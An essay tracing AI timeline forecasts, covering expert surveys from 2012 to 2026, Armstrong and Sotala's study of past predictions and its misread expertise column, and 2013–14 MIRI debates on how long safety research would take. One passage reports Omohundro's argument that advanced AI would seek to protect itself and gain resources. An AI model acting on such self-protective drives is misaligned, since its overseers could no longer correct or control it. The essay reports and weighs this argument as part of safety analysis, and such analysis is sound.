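HLMI's failure to arrive by 2022 is hardly evidence against the respondents, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. A better reason to doubt the 10% date is Muehlhauser's suspicion that people with no idea when a technology will arrive pick a date between 10 and 50 years away. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable forecast when there is no clear path to the technology, and more than 50 feels overconfident. If that is what happened, the 10% date reflects a habit of picking round numbers more than a considered view of the next nine years. But the same habit would have shaped the median of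 2040, so anyone who discounts the early date for this reason has to discount the more reassuring later one too.

These results weren't available to anyone choosing a strategy in 2011. The only similar expert polls published by then were small, and in Sandberg and Bostrom's the median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2028, 17 years away. Müller and Bostrom's results came out in 2014, after Muehlhauser and Salamon had named differential intellectual progress and MIRI had turned to technical research. The 2014 poll could strengthen or weaken existing support for the research-first strategy, but it can't have persuaded the strategy's founders.

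Müller and Bostrom also asked how long it would take to get from HLMI to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. A gap between the two would give safety researchers extra time, with human-level machines to help them. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that the step would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take no more than 30. The AGI conference-goers gave a 90% chance within 30 years, and the most-cited authors gave only 50%. By the most-cited authors' estimates, the median date for superintelligence would be around 2080. Karnofsky's plan to leave the hardest problems until better tools existed would look reasonable to them, and much less so to people at an AGI conference. The conference-goers had thought more about this question, but they were also the group most selected for believing in AGI.

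### Machine-learning researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has since run much larger polls that partly address these complaints. Grace and her colleagues invite researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences and journals, rather than people who attended a meeting about the future. They ran the poll in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they kept the questions almost identical. AI Impacts published the first three rounds at the time and the fourth in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

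| Fielded | Researchers who answered | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the median date barely moved, but because six years had passed, the distance to it shrank by eight years, which is how Grace (2022) reported the change. In the next survey round, the date moved 12 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, and although the surveys can't prove that this caused the shift, no other event of that size is an obvious candidate. The results also count against the theory that experts always place AI the same distance ahead, since that distance shrank in both intervals.

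These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2012–13, although both teams use the abbreviation HLMI. AI Impacts uses it to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2016 that a machine that has just reached human level at the last occupation on a list will probably be far beyond humans at most of the others, so the two milestones could be many years apart. The teams also combined answers differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median answer for each probability, while AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%. The change from 2040 in 2013 to 2061 in 2016 is therefore not evidence that experts had become more pessimistic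 about AI.

In late 2024, published AI researchers put the harder milestone at 2042, two years after the date that attendees of the 2012 AGI conference gave for the easier one. The researchers presumably expected the easier milestone sooner than 2042, so the wider field's forecasts are now about as early as the enthusiasts' were in 2012, or earlier. This weakens the case for discounting the enthusiasts' answers simply because of who they were, though it doesn't show that they were right, since HLMI in either sense could still arrive early or late.

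The wording of the question has had a larger effect than anything else in the series. AI Impacts also asks when all human occupations will be fully automatable, which it calls the full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, and this date should be no later than the date for HLMI. Respondents put it decades later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from 2016 as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for an even chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023 the even chance was at 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks, and the 10% chance was at 2037 and 2027 respectively. In the latest round the even chance for all occupations was at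 2098, 56 years after the date for all tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

This sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for anyone using the surveys to judge how much time there is. In 2023, a defender of the research-first strategy could truthfully quote AI researchers as expecting full automation in the 22nd century, and a critic could quote the same researchers as seeing a one in ten chance of HLMI within four years. Respondents may think of benchmarks when they read "task" and of surgeons and judges when they read "occupation", though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, changing the noun moved the median by more than any plausible correction for selection bias would.

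AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining both kinds of answer and no longer quoting a single median year. In that reanalysis, the surveyed experts gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Giving two dates is an improvement because it shows how wide the uncertainty is. For a safety plan, though, a 20% chance is already rather high, and the years before 2048 are when such a plan would fail.

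These surveys still have a selection problem, but it now biases the date at least partly in the opposite direction. For the 2024 round the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Sceptics who ignore the invitation are still missing. Many people at the leading AI companies are probably missing too, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers are the closest to the newest systems, and the companies' leaders at least expect much faster progress than the typical expert does, so leaving them out most likely makes the date too late. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time for a series whose date had just moved by 12 years in one round and five in the next.

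In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more work on AI safety, while 34% wanted AI to develop more slowly than it was and another 34% wanted it to go faster. So most respondents still held something like the early-2010s preference for research over a slowdown, even though the expected date had moved closer, to 18 years away.

### The polls of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel on AI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a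 50% chance that it will happen by 2047.

That 2050 looks like a return to the mid-century date of 2013, but it describes a different event under a different assumption. The institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, which is much more than doing most professions as well as a typical human. It is also a conditional date. An 80% chance of AGI this century, multiplied by an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, makes about a 40% chance by 2050. Without the condition, the median would fall later. (Medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly, so the 40% is only a rough figure.)

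The institute's 2050 also can't be compared directly with the 2042 from AI Impacts' last round. The institute excludes plumbing, nursing and other physical work, which AI Impacts includes. It also sets the bar at the top tenth of professionals and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper. Either definition could be met first, so the eight-year gap doesn't show that experts grew more cautious between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026. Only dates from the same series, such as the four from AI Impacts, can show that experts changed their minds.

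The panel's shorter-range forecasts are closer to what the early safety writers feared. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled human. The median expert expected an AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster expected it by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037. The intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky feared depends on AI being good at AI research, much of which is software work, not on it beating the best lawyers and accountants. Someone who shares his fear should care more about how soon after 2030 such systems could take over AI research than about the 2050 date, and the expert panel's median for AGI doesn't show how soon that could happen.

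At the other extreme is an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Their median answer therefore falls within five years, about two decades before the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in the same year. The sample is small and a media outlet recruited it, but the definition of AGI probably explains more of the difference. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some it wasn't trained for, and a respondent could reasonably think such systems already existed. Even so, 52% of the researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

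## What studies of past AI predictions found

The surveys recorded what experts believed around 2012, and nobody could check their dates yet. But people had been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and some of their dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala used this older record in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) to judge how far to trust such forecasts. Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at FHI and Kaj Sotala worked with the Singularity Institute, so the study came from inside the community that had settled on research first. They concluded that the forecasts were very poor. One of their main findings rested on a misread spreadsheet, but much of the conclusion holds without it.

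### A bad task for experts

Armstrong and Sotala began with psychological research on when experts judge well. Experts do best when they meet the same kind of problem repeatedly, can break it into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. There is no earlier case to learn from, and the forecaster may retire or die before finding out whether the forecast was right. The only clearly favourable feature Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect and tolerate some errors.

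Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that will succeed with enough effort and money, and managers can estimate it fairly well for projects other than their own. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Forecasters who dated AI from hardware trends treated it as pure grind, often without arguing that no new ideas were needed. Like Muehlhauser and Salamon, Armstrong and Sotala made an exception for whole brain emulation.

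A forecaster can partly make up for a task poorly suited to forecasting by breaking the problem into parts or by making short-range predictions that others can check along the way. Some of the forecasters studied did this, but a surprisingly large number just reported a feeling.

### Ninety-five dates

The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature, and they collected 257 predictions about AI. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include philosophical arguments that computers can't think. Ninety-five of the predictions gave something that could be interpreted as a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year.

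If someone gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance of AI, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He did not adjust the dates of people who had predicted only partial or superintelligent AI, because the collection held roughly equal numbers of both. He also had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" described a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reworking of the same data, notes that a person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and one who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet Armstrong's rule could put them fifty years apart.

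The dataset leaves out people who thought AI was impossible, because they gave no year. In *AI timeline predictions*, his first write-up of the data, Armstrong observed that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to call AI impossible, while later sceptics tended to say that it would take a century or two. The early data therefore lacks the strongest sceptics of the time, which makes the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s look more uniformly optimistic than they were.

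The remaining predictions often differed from one another by fifty years, and seven people named years after 2100. Most of the predictions must be wrong by decades, whichever turns out to be closest.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about why people predict the dates they do. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the estimated death. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (-0.017) between a predictor's age and the number of years they expected to wait.

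The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work look important and far enough off that nobody will catch a mistake during their careers. This theory fit the predictions better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions in the collection had already failed, and their time horizons were distributed much like those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that expertise added nothing to these forecasts, and that recent predictors were probably making the same errors as those who had already been wrong.

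### The misread column

AI Impacts warned in 2015 that the comparison of experts with non-experts was in doubt, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained why. The public dataset had no column that sorted people into experts and non-experts, but it had one for how each person had reached a prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last label seemed to cover both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. It was attached to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the 2012 paper. Sotala thought the paper must have counted the predictions with this label as expert predictions, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

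Because of the mix-up, Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, and two other well-known forecasters each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert. Grace saw about ten obviously doubtful entries among the 95, so the label did overlap with real expertise, but not closely enough to support the finding. Armstrong and Sotala had mostly compared people who gave reasons for their dates with people who didn't. Those groups would naturally look alike, since Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes with whether he mentions hardware trends.

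Even correct labels would not have settled the matter, because with only 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, chance could easily hide a real difference of fifteen percentage points. A reader of Armstrong's first write-up had made a similar point, that the differences he described were within the range of random fluctuation. Armstrong replied that he had skipped formal statistics because, with so little data, they would give a false feeling of certainty. The lack of data was a sensible reason to avoid claiming either that the groups differed or that they didn't.

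After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Predictor's field | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, with AGI researchers and futurists the most optimistic and people outside all three fields the most pessimistic. But the samples are tiny. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 54% seven predictions and the 27% six. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except people outside the three fields. The tendency is faint among AI researchers, because almost as many of them put AI more than 75 years away.

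The claim that experts and laymen predict alike is no longer supported, but there is also no evidence that experts predict better. The differences between the groups' predictions could come from knowledge or from enthusiasm, and since AI had not arrived, nobody had yet been proved right. The column did not affect the argument that the task is poorly suited to experts, the huge disagreement among the predicted dates, or the test of the Maes-Garreau law.

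### How often is "always"?

The claim that AI is always twenty years away also needs some qualification. AI Impacts cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results recorded as single predictions, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which seems to support the claim.

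But most of the 65 forecasts came from the same two decades, so their similarity is not surprising. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found only three published predictions between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power. He also found that 18 of the 65 forecasts came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 came from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, and only five came from the earliest AI scientists. The evidence for "always" therefore comes from a handful of people in the 1950s and 1960s and a much larger, overlapping circle thirty years later.

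AI Impacts found that all six predictions from before 1980 had shorter horizons than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares these early predictions with Michie's survey, which had about ten times as many respondents and produced later dates. The early field as a whole was probably less optimistic than its most quotable members.

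Some of the quotations are doubtful as well. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to doubt its accuracy. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he listed kinds of work in which people would keep their advantage, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

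The mathematician I. J. Good is a better example of a receding date. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years away, so his date had moved 16 years later in eight years.

Even if forecasters always predict AI the same number of years ahead, that doesn't prove bias. In the coin-toss model, AI has the same chance of arriving every year, so the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. At a 3.4% chance per year, the median wait is always about 20 years, and the probability of going 56 years without AI is about 14%. Honest forecasters in 1960 and 2010 could therefore both have said "twenty years". But unless research had visibly advanced, the second forecaster should have responded to the decades without AI by estimating a lower yearly chance and a longer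 wait. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence of a habit of predicting AI about twenty years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes it. In later surveys of machine-learning researchers, the predicted wait shrank, which is also evidence against the habit.

The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2012. The full collection included the fifteen failures, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing a group with itself. AI Impacts also pointed out that failed predictions differ from old ones. A forecast made in 2000 that AI would take fifty years, for example, could not have failed by 2012, even if it was a bad one.

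### Five famous predictions

A second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), repeated the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but also went beyond dates to examine five well-known claims about AI in detail. Armstrong and colleagues submitted it in March 2013, in the same period as the surveys.

Armstrong and colleagues started with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, held the following year. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstract concepts. The organisers were leading experts, some of whom had built computers or programming languages, and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues thought that a reasonable observer at the time should have trusted the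 prediction, even though it turned out to be badly wrong.

Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he criticized the field in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and AI*. He predicted more accurately than the experts that the optimism of the time would fade, and he identified real obstacles, such as the ambiguity of language and people's reliance on context. But he was overconfident when he suggested that digital computers were near their limit.

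The best measurements concern Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements, gave them in random order to nine volunteers, and collected 531 assessments. The volunteers judged 42% to be true or weakly true, allowing two extra years, which is impressive given how specific many of the claims were. Kurzweil's own reviews credited him with 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement, since he was evidently not learning from his misses.

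The other two cases were not about dates. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it, including that the symbol-based AI of 1980 would not succeed. Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and gain resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI could develop such drives, but thought the claim that it very probably would needed further assumptions.

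When Armstrong announced the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that Dreyfus was in the sample because he had turned out to be partly right, and that picking cases this way would naturally highlight mistaken experts and correct laymen. This is a strong objection to any general claim about outsiders, because the five cases can show that credentials sometimes mislead but not how often. The lesson about models also has a limit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was the kind of carefully decomposed model that Armstrong and colleagues recommended, and it centred on the 2050s. That date now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

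### Wider or later

Armstrong and Sotala ended their 2012 paper by calling for much more uncertainty in every AI timeline. More uncertainty makes an early arrival of AI more likely, as well as a late one.

In 1959, Good first guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. Suppose he gave that range a two-in-three chance of being right and thought he was as likely to be too early by any given factor as too late by it. If his uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, he was giving about a 4% chance to arrival within ten years and less than 1% to a wait of more than sixty. Replacing 1½ with 3 keeps the median at 20 years but widens the range to about 7 to 60 years. The chance of arrival within ten years then rises to about 26%, and the chance of waiting more than sixty years to about 16%.

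Evidence that forecasters are unreliable is a reason to widen the forecast. If the median stays the same, a wider forecast makes a short research programme less likely to finish before AI arrives and a long one more likely. A ten-year programme would have a 96% chance of finishing in time under the narrow forecast and a 74% chance under the wide one. A forty-year programme's chance would rise from 4% to 26%, because it can finish in time only if AI arrives surprisingly late.

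Some evidence suggests that forecasters tend to err on the early side, which would justify a later median estimate. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that the surveys gave dates about a decade later, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. The estimate is rough, since about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2051 for AI researchers and 2033 for AGI researchers. AGI researchers also gave earlier dates than AI researchers in the surveys.

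Failed predictions are a poor guide to the size of this bias, because until AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Once an event has happened, errors in both directions are visible. When participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion, some guesses were too early and others too late.

Readers at the time drew different conclusions from the record of past predictions. One person commenting on *AI timeline predictions* said that intelligent machines would not appear in the observable future. Another objected to putting smarter-than-human AI in the same class as the Rapture. This commenter warned that people who set out to distrust experts usually end up trusting their own unexamined guess, and recommended broadening confidence intervals "in both/all directions" instead. Shulman used the record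 partly to argue for later dates. Writing to someone who thought the Singularity was near, he cited a study of past AI predictions and the independent grading of Kurzweil and Moravec's failed forecasts. He put his own median near the end of the century, but added that this estimate was not very stable.

Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, made the most direct use of the study. He cited Armstrong and Sotala for the claim that experts should be expected to do badly, and noted that their database probably over-represented people who thought AI was imminent. He did not conclude from this bias that there was plenty of time. His 70% rule ruled out confidence in a distant date as well as a near one, and he proposed ways of forecasting better, such as stating numerical probabilities and comparing them with group averages. By 2016 he was responding to the view that AI had been overhyped so often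 that current projections were probably too optimistic as well. After reading the old forecasts in context, he advised against drawing any strong conclusion from them.

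## How long safety research was expected to take

The research-first strategy compares how long human-level AI will take to arrive with how long it will take to make such an AI safe. Surveys and studies of past predictions cover only the first. Few people could have estimated the second, since only a handful were working on Friendly AI. Their views on research time appear in online comments, a transcribed meeting and a few essays, mostly from 2013 and 2014, and usually in arguments about something else.

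### Two mentions of fifty years

The figure that looks most like an estimate, 50 years, entered the discussion as a premise that no one had argued for. In a LessWrong comment on Hurford's (2013) *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, wrote that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build a general AI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 slightly superhuman AIs, running 1,200 times faster than people, could do it in less than a month. He took the number of people and years from the view he was criticising, that the world was probably doomed and MIRI was the most likely thing to save it. Shulman himself doubted that a dozen researchers could race ahead of everyone else in AI. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on the site, replied by asking how anyone could safely solve "a 50-year problem" in one month.

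Yudkowsky mentioned fifty years too, at the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he describes an AI that changes its own code by testing mutated policies in simulation and keeping whichever worked best. He said people could perhaps get something useful out of it with "an additional 50 years of research", but that it scared him. This was a guess at how long it would take to rescue an unsafe design, and it leaves open how long a safe one would take from the start.

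MIRI could not give a better number, because an estimate of how long a project will take usually starts from a list of its parts, and MIRI was still writing that list. In October 2013 it planned to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems between the present and a working Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's own next task was to describe a batch of open problems, maybe in a first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser hoped technical work would show, among other things, how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than a merely general one, which he didn't expect to learn "from a philosopher's chair".

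Yudkowsky's earlier deadlines are another reason for caution. Shulman reminded him that he had once tried to create an AI before nanotechnology wars expected in 2015. Yudkowsky had long since disowned much of what he believed in those years, but nobody cited past research schedules that had proved accurate.

### What "medium probability" meant

As an effective altruist, Hurford tried to give where his money would do the most good, and he wanted to compare MIRI with other places to donate. He asked how MIRI defined success and why it claimed a medium probability of achieving it. Yudkowsky replied that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, though he would not feel he had wasted his life if others picked up MIRI's work and it mattered. He justified the probability by saying that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work and that MIRI was getting an early start on what was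 probably "a highly serial time-sensitive task". He also asked why anyone would doubt that paying for workshops and researchers would bring progress if this were an ordinary maths problem of no great importance.

A commenter called Furcas answered that progress was not in doubt, but that MIRI had one chance to get Friendly AI right and was racing researchers who had an easier problem. If those researchers finished first, Furcas argued, being 80% of the way there would be useless. Furcas was comparing S with T, and Yudkowsky's reply about neglect doesn't settle that comparison. An extra researcher will probably achieve a lot on a neglected problem, but the problem may still be enormous.

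Yudkowsky declined to give a probability, saying he had no idea how to estimate one. He said the people who thought his goal impossible would have said the same about things he had already done, such as writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world and using it to recruit mathematical olympiad medallists. He preferred to ask whether anyone knew a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem.

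Others in Hurford's thread did give numbers, though for different things. Furcas thought the future was unlikely to go well, but that if it did, there was a more than 10% and maybe 50% chance that MIRI would turn out to have been valuable. One supporter gave MIRI about 10% but said they couldn't break the figure down. Another commenter guessed that MIRI had about a 5% chance of directly having a big impact. Shulman thought that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk by less than ten percentage points, which he still considered worth paying for. Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky's "medium" was only meant to exclude chances like one in a million, in which case 10% would easily count as medium.

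None of these figures implies a particular research time. A 5% chance of success could come from a programme that needs a century, or from one that needs ten years but whose results the eventual builders of AI will probably ignore. Shulman listed some of what a real estimate would need: the difficulty of general AI and of Friendly AI, the productivity of a small team and of the rest of the world, and how institutions would react to signs that AI was close. He found that Yudkowsky's opinions on nearly all of these pointed towards a larger role for MIRI. That is suspicious because the questions are mostly separate, so an unbiased person would expect some of the answers to point the other way.

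Shulman also proposed ways to measure the speed of the research. He would stop complaining if a small MIRI team produced two advances as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a major tool for reasoning about cause and effect. As a more modest test, he suggested that a jury of AI researchers compare the results of MIRI's workshops with other work, without knowing, as far as possible, who had produced which. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI should keep advances as important as Pearl's from the general public, and that academics were poor judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence. He may have been right on both counts, but without such a test donors could not tell whether the work would take ten years or a hundred.

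### Why an extra decade might be worth more than extra money

Much of the case for starting early rests on Yudkowsky's idea of "serial" research, in which each step depends on the one before. Twice as many people can finish easily divided work in about half the time, but extra people shorten serial research much less. A field with a lot of serial work ahead of it therefore needs a long time, and more funding can't shorten that time by much.

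Yudkowsky applied this to the whole economy in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (June 2013). He wrote that he had grown up thinking of economic growth as one of the main sources of human welfare, and that he would still think so if the future held only steady technological progress. But he expected a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, while people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces, and it would probably benefit more from brute computing power. Growth supplies more researchers and computers, so it should help unfriendly AI more.

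Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the most likely cause of failure was the length of the chain of research needed for stable self-improvement, which would let an AI rewrite itself without losing its goals. He would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035. He asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up economic growth that happened to come along. He didn't suggest that anyone should try to damage the economy, since one person's effect would be tiny.

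An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose safety research needs 12 years of sequential steps, however many people take part, followed by 200 person-years of work that can be divided among researchers. Twenty researchers would finish in 12 + 200/20 = 22 years. Suppose human-level AI needs only 2 years of sequential steps, followed by 24,000 person-years of shared work. Then 1,000 researchers would finish in 2 + 24,000/1,000 = 26 years. The table shows how these times change as the fields grow.

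| Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Safety research ready after | Human-level AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 22 years | 26 years |
| 40 | 2,000 | 17 years | 14 years |
| 200 | 2,000 | 13 years | 14 years |

Doubling both fields turns a four-year lead for safety into a three-year deficit, which is the outcome Yudkowsky worried about. If the safety field grows tenfold while the capability field only doubles, safety finishes a year ahead, which is close to what several of his critics expected. One commenter noted that the safety field was so small that even a little more money or influence could transform it. Another thought chip-making was more serial than safety research, because investors had already saturated it with money and had probably used up the gains from adding people, while hardly anyone had tried adding people to safety research.

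Other objections were to the argument's premises. Paul Christiano, a researcher who took part in MIRI's workshops, thought the argument needed a long list of claims to be true together. He gave each claim at most an even chance and the whole list less than 1%. Even if they all held, he thought the harm from growth would be quite small. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He said a moon landing would have looked impossible if judged this way. He also thought some of Christiano's even chances should be nearer 90%. The crucial claim was that Friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems that are harder to divide among researchers than the work on unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky put the odds of this at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour (roughly 67 to 80%). He called it the main weak point of his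 case, but thought the opposite claim weaker still. He relied on the argument more than anyone, but gave no evidence for these odds beyond his sense of the problems.

Growth affects more than the number of researchers. Several commenters expected a stagnant world to be more bitter, less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks in the hope of restoring growth. One thought better education and public debate would help people handle AI well even if its final advance was very fast. Yudkowsky later said the debate had made him question his conclusion, but not yet reject it.

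These arguments matter more to the choice of policy than to research time. Whether growth is good or bad on balance, if safety research is largely serial, delaying AI by ten years gives it nearly ten more years of progress, while doubling its budget gives it much less. The serial argument therefore helps explain why MIRI was in a hurry in 2013, but it is an equally good reason to want a slower race. Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would be better, but he had no practical way to act on that.

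### Faster researchers and late problems

Shulman's conditional sentence raises a strong objection to the importance of serial work. Faster thinkers can finish a chain of steps sooner, even when extra people would help little. At 1,200 times human speed, fifty years of human work takes about 15 days, even if none of it can be divided. If reasonably safe AIs of that kind arrived before dangerous ones, they could do decades of serial thinking in a few weeks. Shulman also expected most of the AI community to join the safety effort once AI was visibly close. He pointed out that well-known people such as Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, already took the risk seriously but thought it too early to act. On this view, the research would take less time as AI drew nearer.

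Wei Dai thought the central difficulty was philosophical, and that calling it a "control problem" would make it sound like engineering and lead people to overestimate how much more money and researchers would help. He thought AIs with limited abilities would probably be better at improving AI than at answering philosophical questions, so using them might speed up AI development more than safety research. He also asked how people could check fifty years of work in a month, when experience with slower and weaker systems would hardly have prepared them for it. Shulman answered that people could give the AIs small questions, such as finding a machine-checkable proof, and use many AIs to check one another. He didn't claim this would be free of risk, but he thought the leader in a technology race usually had more than a month's advantage, which might be enough.

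In the same thread, Wei Dai also suggested that researchers might have to get most of the way to a general AI before they could begin on many of the problems specific to Friendliness, and that those problems might then take much longer than finishing the AI. In that case, neither an early start nor a distant arrival date would help with them, because work on them would always begin shortly before AI arrived. Safety would come first only if everyone who could finish the AI chose to wait. MIRI's side accepted this but replied that there were other Friendliness problems to work on straight away. Wei Dai answered that MIRI was instead concentrating on problems such as decision theory, which would also bring general AI closer.

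### When to do the work

Even if safety research will probably take a long time, though how long is uncertain, it does not follow that everyone should begin it now. In 2014 Ord described when each kind of work is most valuable. His argument for delaying research was nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what work will be useful, while his reasons for acting early applied to other kinds of work.

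A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. Skills, good management and political influence are also useful for longer if people acquire them early, provided they are easy to maintain. Ord estimated that money in a bank or the stock market would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He added that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse, and that growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

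Serial depth was Ord's last reason to start early, and the one he trusted least. He compared research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. But in the business examples he knew, such chains of steps seemed to take a couple of years at most, which would leave plenty of time in a wait of 25 to 35 years. The comparison with business may not hold, because most business projects apply existing methods, while Friendly AI, according to the people working on it, needed theories that nobody had yet developed. Still, Ord's doubt is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, who had asserted that the chain was long without describing its steps.

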